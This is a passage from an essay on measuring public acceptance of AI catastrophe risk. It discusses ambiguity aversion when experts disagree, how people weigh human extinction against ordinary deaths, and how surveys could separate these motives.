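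A simpler check is to ask people after their choice what risk they had in mind. Suppose 40% of respondents did not believe the stated 1% risk, and 70% of them refused, compared with 37% of the rest, so that 50% refused overall. Dropping the disbelievers would cut the refusal rate to 37%, but that figure would hold for the public only if disbelievers would tolerate as much risk as everyone else. They may well tolerate less, since distrust of AI could explain both their disbelief and their refusal. People may also misreport the risk they had in mind to justify their choice. For example, a woman who refused on principle may say she thought the risk was really 10%. It is safer to report results for the whole sample alongside those for believers.

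Asking for the switching point measures p* more directly. An interviewer could offer the same benefits at a risk of 10%, then 3%, then 1%, and continue until the respondent accepts. Her p(doom) shouldn't affect her answer, because she is choosing a limit rather than estimating AI's actual risk. But she has to believe each offer, and the earlier problems with anchoring and holding out for a better offer remain. Describing an imaginary planet might help her set aside her views on real AI companies, though she may accept more risk for other people's planet than for her own.

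Researchers who ask people for both a switching point and a p(doom) can test the answers against a separate vote on whether to build AI. Both questions should use the same catastrophe, period and format, so that any distortion from the format may cancel out. People should mostly vote no if their p(doom) is above their switching point and yes if it is below. If the two groups voted alike, at least one of the questions would not be measuring what it was supposed to.

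## Whether disputed probabilities make people more cautious

A survey that asks whether people would accept AI at a 1% risk of catastrophe states the risk far more precisely than anyone knows it. Experts' estimates differ by large factors, and someone who would accept a known 1% risk might refuse a risk that one expert puts at 0.1% and another at 10%. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, which means disliking a gamble more when its probability is unknown or disputed than when it is known. If many people feel this way, surveys that give a single figure overstate the public's willingness to accept AI.

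### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described choices that no single probability can explain. In one example, two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player wins $100 by drawing the colour she bets on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn.

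If they were choosing the urn with the better chance, they would have to believe that the unknown urn offers less than a 50% chance of red and less than a 50% chance of black. Both can't be true, because the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which implies

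P(red) > P(black)

But the same people prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts their other choice. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally rather than in a controlled experiment, but many people chose the known urn even when it held only 49 winning balls. Some stuck with their choices after reconsidering them, including the statistician Leonard Savage, though those choices violated his own axioms of rational choice. Ellsberg also thought that a probability could be highly ambiguous despite plenty of information if experts disagreed about it, as they do about AI.

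### Two experts and one decision

Suppose a woman has a p* of 6% when the risk is known. One expert tells her the risk from AI is 0.1%, and another tells her it is 10%. If she averages the figures, she gets 5.05% and accepts. If she puts 70% of the weight on the worse figure, she acts on a risk of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 7.03% and refuses. She starts refusing once the worse figure gets about 60% of the weight.

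This is an example of a weighted worst-case model, in which

value of AI = α × (expected utility on the worst estimate) + (1 − α) × (expected utility on the best estimate)

Here α is 0.7. Ellsberg proposed a similar rule that combines a person's best guess with the worst estimate she finds reasonable. If she has 60% confidence in her average of 5.05%, she acts on 0.6 × 5.05% + 0.4 × 10% = 7.03% again.

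Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed an alternative in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*:

value of AI = q₁ × φ(expected utility if expert 1 is right) + q₂ × φ(expected utility if expert 2 is right)

The q's are the probabilities she gives to each expert being right, and φ is a curve that rises ever more slowly, so she loses more if the pessimist is right than she gains if the optimist is right, even when the two are equally far from the average.

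The table applies both models to pairs of experts whose estimates average 5.05%. A catastrophe has a utility of 0, and AI going well has a utility of 1. The table uses φ(x) = −e^(−18x), with 18 chosen so that the two models roughly agree in the last row.

| The two experts' estimates | Risk she acts on, weighted worst case | Risk she acts on, smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| Both 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
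| 4% and 6.1% | 5.47% | 5.15% |
| 2% and 8.1% | 6.27% | 5.85% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 7.03% | 7.01% |

In the smooth model, small disagreements have little effect on the decision. If the estimates were 2% and 8.1%, the woman would accept AI under the smooth model but refuse it under the other model. A survey that varied the size of the disagreement could therefore help show which model describes people better.

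A respondent who gives more weight to the worse of two experts' estimates isn't always ambiguity averse. If she suspects that the optimistic expert is protecting an AI company, she may believe there is a 70% chance that the pessimist is right. She would refuse the risk for either reason, so researchers would have to ask her what she believes.

Ellsberg noticed that his rule favours familiar courses of action, even risky ones, because people think they know the odds. Applied to AI, the rule would usually favour refusing the technology. But the risks of pandemics and nuclear war in a world without AI are also disputed, and a person who kept that in mind would have less reason to treat refusal as the safe choice.

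### Evidence from other risks

Viscusi and Chesson (1999), in *Hopes and Fears*, asked 266 business owners and managers about risks from climate change. The respondents disliked ambiguity when a loss was unlikely but liked it when a loss was likely, with the change at around 50%. When the risk is low, people fear that the higher estimates are right, and when it is high, they hope that the lower ones are. Most questions about accepting AI involve low risks, so we should expect disagreement about the probability to make people more cautious. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 80% likely may instead welcome the disagreement.

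Ambiguity aversion probably has little effect on the value of a statistical life (VSL). *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) shows that it raises the VSL if an extra dollar is worth more to a person alive than dead, much as a higher background risk of death does. Someone likely to die anyway has less use for her money, so she spends it more readily to reduce her risk. If money is worth nothing after death, the VSL is proportional to 1 / (1 − risk), so acting on a risk of 7.03% instead of 5.05% raises it by only 2%. Treich's numerical example also suggests that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to place on reducing ambiguous risks.

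Disputed probabilities can still have a large effect on a decision about AI, because the VSL applies only to small, definite improvements in safety. The woman with log utility and a life worth ten times her lifetime consumption would give up 40% of that consumption to remove a 5.05% risk, and 50% to remove a 7.03% risk. Economists can therefore use an ordinary VSL for a safety measure with a known effect, but they can't assume that expert disagreement is irrelevant to whether people would accept AI.

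Insurers have more practice with uncertain risks than most people. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurers what they would charge to cover homes against floods, hurricanes and fires that would each cost $100,000 in claims. In some scenarios, two advisory firms agreed that the yearly risk was 1%. In others, they agreed only on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. Average premiums for a one-year contract were 25% higher when the firms agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed.

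Averaging could account for most of that increase. Cabantous and colleagues had matched the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2% (the square root of their product), which is 1%. The ordinary average is 1.25%, so an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity might also charge 25% more. They still found an effect after allowing for averaging, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 when it should have been $1,250. Part of the effect is probably real, because median premiums were at least 50% higher under ambiguity, which averaging can't explain. A survey about AI could easily have the same problem, because 0.1% and 10% have a geometric mean of 1% but an average of 5.05%.

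Whether the firms disagreed or shared a vague estimate made little difference overall. Insurers charged 8% less for disagreement in the fire scenario and somewhat more in the flood and hurricane scenarios, though the flood and hurricane differences could have been chance. Disagreement about fires also damaged trust. When the firms disagreed, 52% of insurers rejected the statement that both had done their work very well, compared with 8% when the firms agreed on 1%. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement had no clear effect on trust. AI is probably more like hurricanes than fires, because few people would expect experts to agree about it. But experiments in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012) suggest that people can treat the same probabilities differently in different contexts, so it would be worth testing both disagreement and shared vague estimates for AI.

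Members of the public also seem to lean towards the worse possibility. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) reports how much Americans would pay to remove the weed killer atrazine from their drinking water. The average was $229 a year among those who thought it put them at risk, $83 among those who thought it didn't, and $168 among those who weren't sure. The unsure group answered as if they put 58% of the weight on being at risk. For bisphenol-A, a chemical in some plastic bottles, the same calculation gives 79%. The woman in the example needed a weight of about 60% to refuse AI. But the unsure respondents may just have thought they were more likely than not to be at risk, in which case they were not showing ambiguity aversion.

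### Should researchers correct for it?

Viscusi and colleagues regard ambiguity aversion as a bias that leads governments to spend too much on uncertain dangers and too little on larger, known ones. If a person's best estimate of her chance of winning a single gamble is 50%, they argue, the gamble should be worth as much to her as one with a known 50% chance. By the same reasoning, the woman should accept AI at an average risk of 5.05%, which is below her p* of 6%.

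*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) provides the best evidence that some ambiguity aversion is a mistake. In an experiment with 708 Americans, 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a better chance of winning. An ambiguous bet is never worse than a coin toss if it pays out when two balls drawn from an urn of unknown mix match in colour, with the first ball put back before the second is drawn. If a share r of the balls is red, the chance of a match is r² + (1 − r)², which is 50% when r is one half and higher for every other mix. The study found that misunderstanding was not the main reason for people's choices. Neither model in the table can explain these choices, because the ambiguous bet is better even in the worst case.

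Ellsberg defends a more moderate kind of caution. He imagines a critic objecting that the person is counting the bad possibilities twice, since her average already includes them. The person replies that she would trust her average "if we were betting with pennies", but with more at stake she wants protection in case it is badly wrong. Ellsberg sees no obvious reason why this caution would make her worse off in the long run, though he admits that the argument for it isn't conclusive.

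His defence seems stronger for AI than for urns. To correct the woman's answer, an analyst needs a better estimate of the risk than hers, and there is no agreed one. Even an average of expert estimates depends on which experts the analyst includes and how the analyst combines their estimates. But this disagreement doesn't justify choosing an option that is worse on every expert's estimate.

If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, researchers should report the woman's p* as 6%, the figure for a known risk, and compare it with the best available estimate of AI's risk. If it is reasonable, they should report how p* changes with the amount of disagreement. Suppose the pessimist's estimate is always 100 times the optimist's, and she still gives the pessimist's 70% of the weight. She would then accept AI only if the average of the two estimates were below 4.3%. A government that compared her 6% with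 an average estimate of 5.05% would approve an AI that she would refuse. Publishing both figures is safest, because the choice between them depends on how governments should treat uncertainty, which a survey can't settle.

### How a survey could isolate the effect

To test whether disputed probabilities make people more cautious, researchers would need to keep the average risk the same and vary only how much experts disagree. No published survey appears to have done this for an AI catastrophe. The Australian gamble and the online vote both left out expert disagreement.

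A suitable survey could give three random groups the same benefits with a 1% average risk of extinction:

- experts agree that the risk is 1%;
- experts agree that it is between 0.1% and 1.9%, with no value in that range more likely than another; or
- half of the experts say 0.1% and half say 1.9%, and both halves have equally good records.

Yes-or-no answers might miss the effect. A person who puts 70% of the weight on the worse figure would act as if the risk were 1.36% in the third group, so only people with a p* between 1% and 1.36% would change their answers. A better method would be to raise and lower both estimates in proportion to find each person's switching point. If everyone weighted the estimates this way, each person's switching point, measured by the average risk, would be 26% lower in the third group than in the first.

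The order of the estimates should also vary at random, because Viscusi and other co-authors found in earlier work that people perceive a higher risk when they read the unfavourable evidence last.

Respondents should also be told whether anyone can find out which experts are right. If the woman whose utility is 1 if AI goes well, 0.94 without AI and 0 in a catastrophe accepts AI now at an average risk of 5.05%, she gains 0.0095 over having no AI. If she could first learn which expert was right, she would accept at 0.1% and refuse at 10%, for an average gain of about 0.03. Waiting would therefore be worth three times as much to her, provided the delay did her little harm, even if she had no aversion to ambiguity. If respondents aren't told whether the dispute can be settled, researchers could misread a sensible wish for more research as a dislike of disputed odds.

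A final question could test whether people would accept a higher risk to avoid a disputed one. Respondents would choose between two AIs with the same benefits, one with a known 5% risk of catastrophe and one whose risk some experts put at 1% and others at 4%. The second AI is safer whichever experts are right. If many people still chose the first, that would be a good reason to correct for ambiguity aversion before using their answers to guide policy.

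## Whether extinction counts as more than the deaths it causes

Even if experts agreed that AI carried a 1% risk of extinction, people might not treat it like other 1% risks of dying, because extinction would also kill everyone they love and prevent anyone from being born afterwards. Economic models that count only each person's own death leave out this difference, so they overestimate p* if the difference matters to people.

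In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit considered how much extinction matters by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, but extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

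Let L be the badness of losing humanity's future, as a multiple of the badness of everyone now alive dying. If the survivors are certain to rebuild, going from no deaths to 99% of people dying adds 0.99, and going from 99% to everyone adds 0.01 + L. Parfit's view therefore requires an L above 0.98, which means that losing the future is at least about as bad as eight billion deaths. Someone who disagrees with him and sets L lower may still care a good deal about the future.

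### Which step people think is worse

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on about 2,500 people. In the first study, 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. In later studies, 1,251 members of the British public, 855 members of the American public and 196 Oxford students ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the step from 80% dead to extinction.

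Participants were randomly assigned to read different versions. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. The last described a long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless it died out.

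| Version | British public: second step worse | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and neglect the future. The zebra results support this, since people presumably feel less for each zebra and so pay more attention to the species. The British infertility results also support it, but the smaller rise in the United States could be due to chance.

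The researchers also recruited 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. Of those who read the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% thought the second step was worse. Anyone from this community who designs a survey about AI should be careful not to assume that respondents share their view of extinction.

A reminder a few sentences long roughly doubled the share of the public who agreed with Parfit. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him, so the answers people gave after the reminder may be closer to what they would think after reflection. But the reminder hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind, and half of the British participants who read it still thought the first step was worse.

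The reminder may also have changed what people believed about recovery, rather than what they valued. Suppose a participant thinks that humanity has a chance r of recovering after 80% of people die. The first step then costs 0.8 + (1 − r) × L, and the second costs 0.2 + r × L. The second is worse only when

(2r − 1) × L > 0.6

For the second step to be worse, L has to be above 0.6 if recovery is certain and above 1 if its chance is 80%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% or less will find the first step worse however much she values the future, because at least half of the danger to that future comes with the first 80% of deaths. The basic version didn't mention recovery, while the last version included a guarantee that it would happen. Some of the people who disagreed with Parfit may therefore have cared greatly about later generations but doubted that humanity would recover.

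### How much priority people give to preventing extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,004 Americans and 143 people in China. In the three that included the question, 66% to 70% of participants said extinction within about a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said good, and the rest said neither. From a list of reasons why it would be bad, Americans rated the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die as the strongest. The first two concern more than the deaths, so people do recognise such reasons when someone mentions them.

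Some people may value the survival of humanity for its own sake, apart from the happiness of future people. In an early study for *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a long future with few people alive at once to a shorter one. One such long future had one million people alive at a time for 300,000 years.

How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on how they are asked. Of the 185 Americans in the first study, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve that status, they gave a median answer of 30%, but their median estimate of the actual risk was 5%. In China, the medians were 40% and 15%. Since 71% of the Americans set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, at least a third of the Americans both called preventing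 extinction the highest priority and implied that extinction wasn't likely enough to justify this.

Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Its rank varied more from person to person than any other issue's. Schubert and colleagues had earlier asked Americans about funding without having them rank issues, and those participants tended to say that preventing extinction deserved funding more than areas such as education and healthcare.

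The 30% threshold is not a p*, because the question offered no benefit in return for the risk. A person could give 30% as her threshold and still refuse an additional 1% risk from AI.

A threshold of 30% looks like what we would expect from people who count only deaths. Spread over a century, a 30% chance of extinction is about 25 million expected deaths a year, while 62 million people now die each year from all causes. If people thought losing the future was ten times as bad as the deaths, a risk of about 3% would be as serious to them as a 30% risk is to people who count only deaths.

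But two experiments suggest that people don't calculate this way. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans began by considering a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not detectably change how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues. Even 9.5% is too high for someone who weighs risks in proportion to the deaths they would cause, because humanity is about 8,200 times larger than the city, so the matching threshold for the city would be far above 100%.

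In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Their thresholds and priorities were about the same as those of an untrained group. Their median estimate of the risk was 5% rather than 12%, which made extinction look less urgent. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity in thresholds and priorities might mean that people's priorities are fairly fixed, or that the training didn't carry over to such an unusual subject.

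### One large accident or many small ones

Extinction would also kill everyone at once, which might seem worse to people than the same number of separate deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for spreading deaths out when the expected number is the same. In the earlier example of a town of 100,000 people, a catastrophe-averse planner would accept one death a year to avoid a yearly 1-in-100,000 chance of losing everyone.

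The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes looked for this preference among passengers on the London Underground in 1994. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports the answers of 222 people in discussion groups. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich say the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but people who saw no difference would have disagreed too.

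When asked in a second question how they would spend a fixed budget that could prevent 25 to 30 deaths, 46% of the passengers chose to prevent small accidents, 23% chose large ones, and 31% thought the two equally good. Some doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because the causes are so hard to predict. These passengers' answers may reflect that doubt more than any view about which deaths are worse.

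Other research has found similar results. Of the 19 survey results on risks to life that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show a preference for concentrating deaths, three show catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. Fairness seems to be one reason. In one study, 52 of 53 people preferred giving everyone on an island the same small dose of a scarce serum to giving half of them a full dose, even though sharing it made a very high death toll more likely. Another is grief. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together, so that nobody is left to mourn the others.

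Neither reason applies well to extinction. Schelling's logic implies that extinction would be better than a disaster with survivors, because it would leave nobody to grieve, and few people would accept that conclusion. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and one of the three that found catastrophe aversion concerned nuclear accidents, which are more like an AI catastrophe than road crashes are. The evidence therefore gives little support for lowering p* just because people would die together, but it is almost no help in judging how much the loss of humanity's future matters.

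The results also depend on how researchers combine people's answers. An ordinary average of the passengers' ratios puts the value of preventing a death in a large accident at 0.98 times the value of preventing one in a small accident. A newer index lowers this to 0.79. It gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compares the average scores. Philip Thomas, an engineer at City University London, argues in *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* that the index is biased towards low values.

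A few people who think extinction is thousands of times worse than other disasters could determine the result or barely affect it, depending on which of the two methods is used. Suppose nine people see no difference between two kinds of death, and a tenth thinks one kind is 100 times worse. The average ratio is 10.9, but the index is only 1.11. The tenth person's answer accounts for most of the average, but how strongly she feels has almost no effect on the index. Her answer would not change a median at all.

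### When large numbers stop mattering

People may also fail to feel how much worse a very large loss is, which Slovic (2007) calls psychic numbing in *If I look at the mass I will never act*. In one experiment he describes, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. They seem to have judged the share of people saved as well as the number.

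Numbing could make someone who cares about strangers answer an AI survey as if she cared only about herself. She can imagine her own death clearly, but adding eight billion other deaths hardly changes how she feels. The grant experiment also suggests this might not happen, because people respond to the share of a group that is affected, and extinction kills 100% of humanity.

Comparing options side by side seems to help people take numbers into account. In Israeli experiments that Slovic describes, people gave more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight. But when they had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. An AI survey could ask about extinction alongside a smaller disaster instead of on its own.

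Slovic also notes an argument that each additional death should count for more when losses are very large, because such losses threaten a whole community's survival. If that is right, a survey distorted by people's numbness to large losses would overstate the risk they would accept on reflection.

### How these concerns change p*

The risk that the woman with 40 years left, who would gain 20 if AI went well, would accept depends heavily on whom she counts. In the table, everyone alive has 40 years left on average and would also gain 20, except her two children, who have 70 years left each.

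| What she counts | Years gained | Years lost in an extinction | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own life | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Herself and her two children | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Everyone alive, per person | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Everyone alive, with losses counting double | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Everyone alive, and a lost future 0.6 times as bad as the deaths | 20 | 64 | 24% |
| The same, but 10 times as bad | 20 | 440 | 4% |
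| The same, but 48.5 times as bad | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |

If she counts only her own death, a 1% risk of extinction is the same to her as any other 1% risk of dying. Adding her children lowers her p* because 20 more years is a smaller gain relative to the time they have left. As explained earlier, adding strangers makes no difference unless harm to them matters more to her than an equal benefit, perhaps because they haven't agreed to the gamble.

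Concern for the future can lower p* much further, but it probably doesn't explain why half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. By this calculation, they would have to consider the lost future at least 48.5 times as bad as everyone's death. Without prompting, only about a fifth to a quarter of the British and American participants considered the lost future more than 0.6 times as bad, assuming they believed humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe.

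Refusing a 1% risk doesn't show which reason someone had. Suppose a man counts only his own life and expects AI to add four months to the 40 years he has left. His p* is 0.8%. The woman expects the full 20 years, but if she thinks the lost future would be 50 times as bad as the deaths, her p* is just under 1%. Both would refuse the 1% risk. If a colony on another planet were certain to carry on humanity's future, her p* would return to about 33%, while his would stay at 0.8%.

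A better future can also raise p*, if people need AI to reach it. Suppose the woman values humanity's future without AI as much as 400 years of her own life. Her p* is 4% if AI wouldn't improve that future and 49% if AI would make it twice as good, because refusing AI would then also mean giving up a great deal. In Schubert and colleagues' last version, anyone who survived would get the wonderful future, so the responses can't show how people would choose if they needed AI to reach it.

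### How a survey could separate the motives

Researchers could keep the benefit at 20 more years of life and change only what happens if things go wrong. The table shows the highest risk that three kinds of people, each with 40 years left to live, would accept. The first row describes the private medical treatment suggested earlier, and the others an AI that benefits everyone.

| What happens if things go wrong | Counts only the years of people now alive | Also thinks a lost future 10 times as bad as the deaths | Refuses any gamble that could harm others |
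|---|---|---|---|
| Only the patient dies | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% of people die and the rest rebuild | 38% | 38% | 0% |
| Nobody dies early, but no more children are born | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Everyone dies | 33% | 4% | 0% |

The infertility question separates the first two groups best, because it removes the deaths but keeps the loss of the future. The 100% in the first column is unrealistic, since many people want children or grandchildren of their own. Researchers could allow for that by comparing respondents who hope to have more descendants with those who don't.

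The second row works only if respondents believe that the survivors will rebuild, so researchers should ask them afterwards how likely they thought that was. They should also ask some respondents the extinction question first, before the other rows remind them of the future. If answers to the last row are much lower when people have already considered infertility, researchers will have found the same instability as Schubert and colleagues, and should report p* both with and without the reminder.
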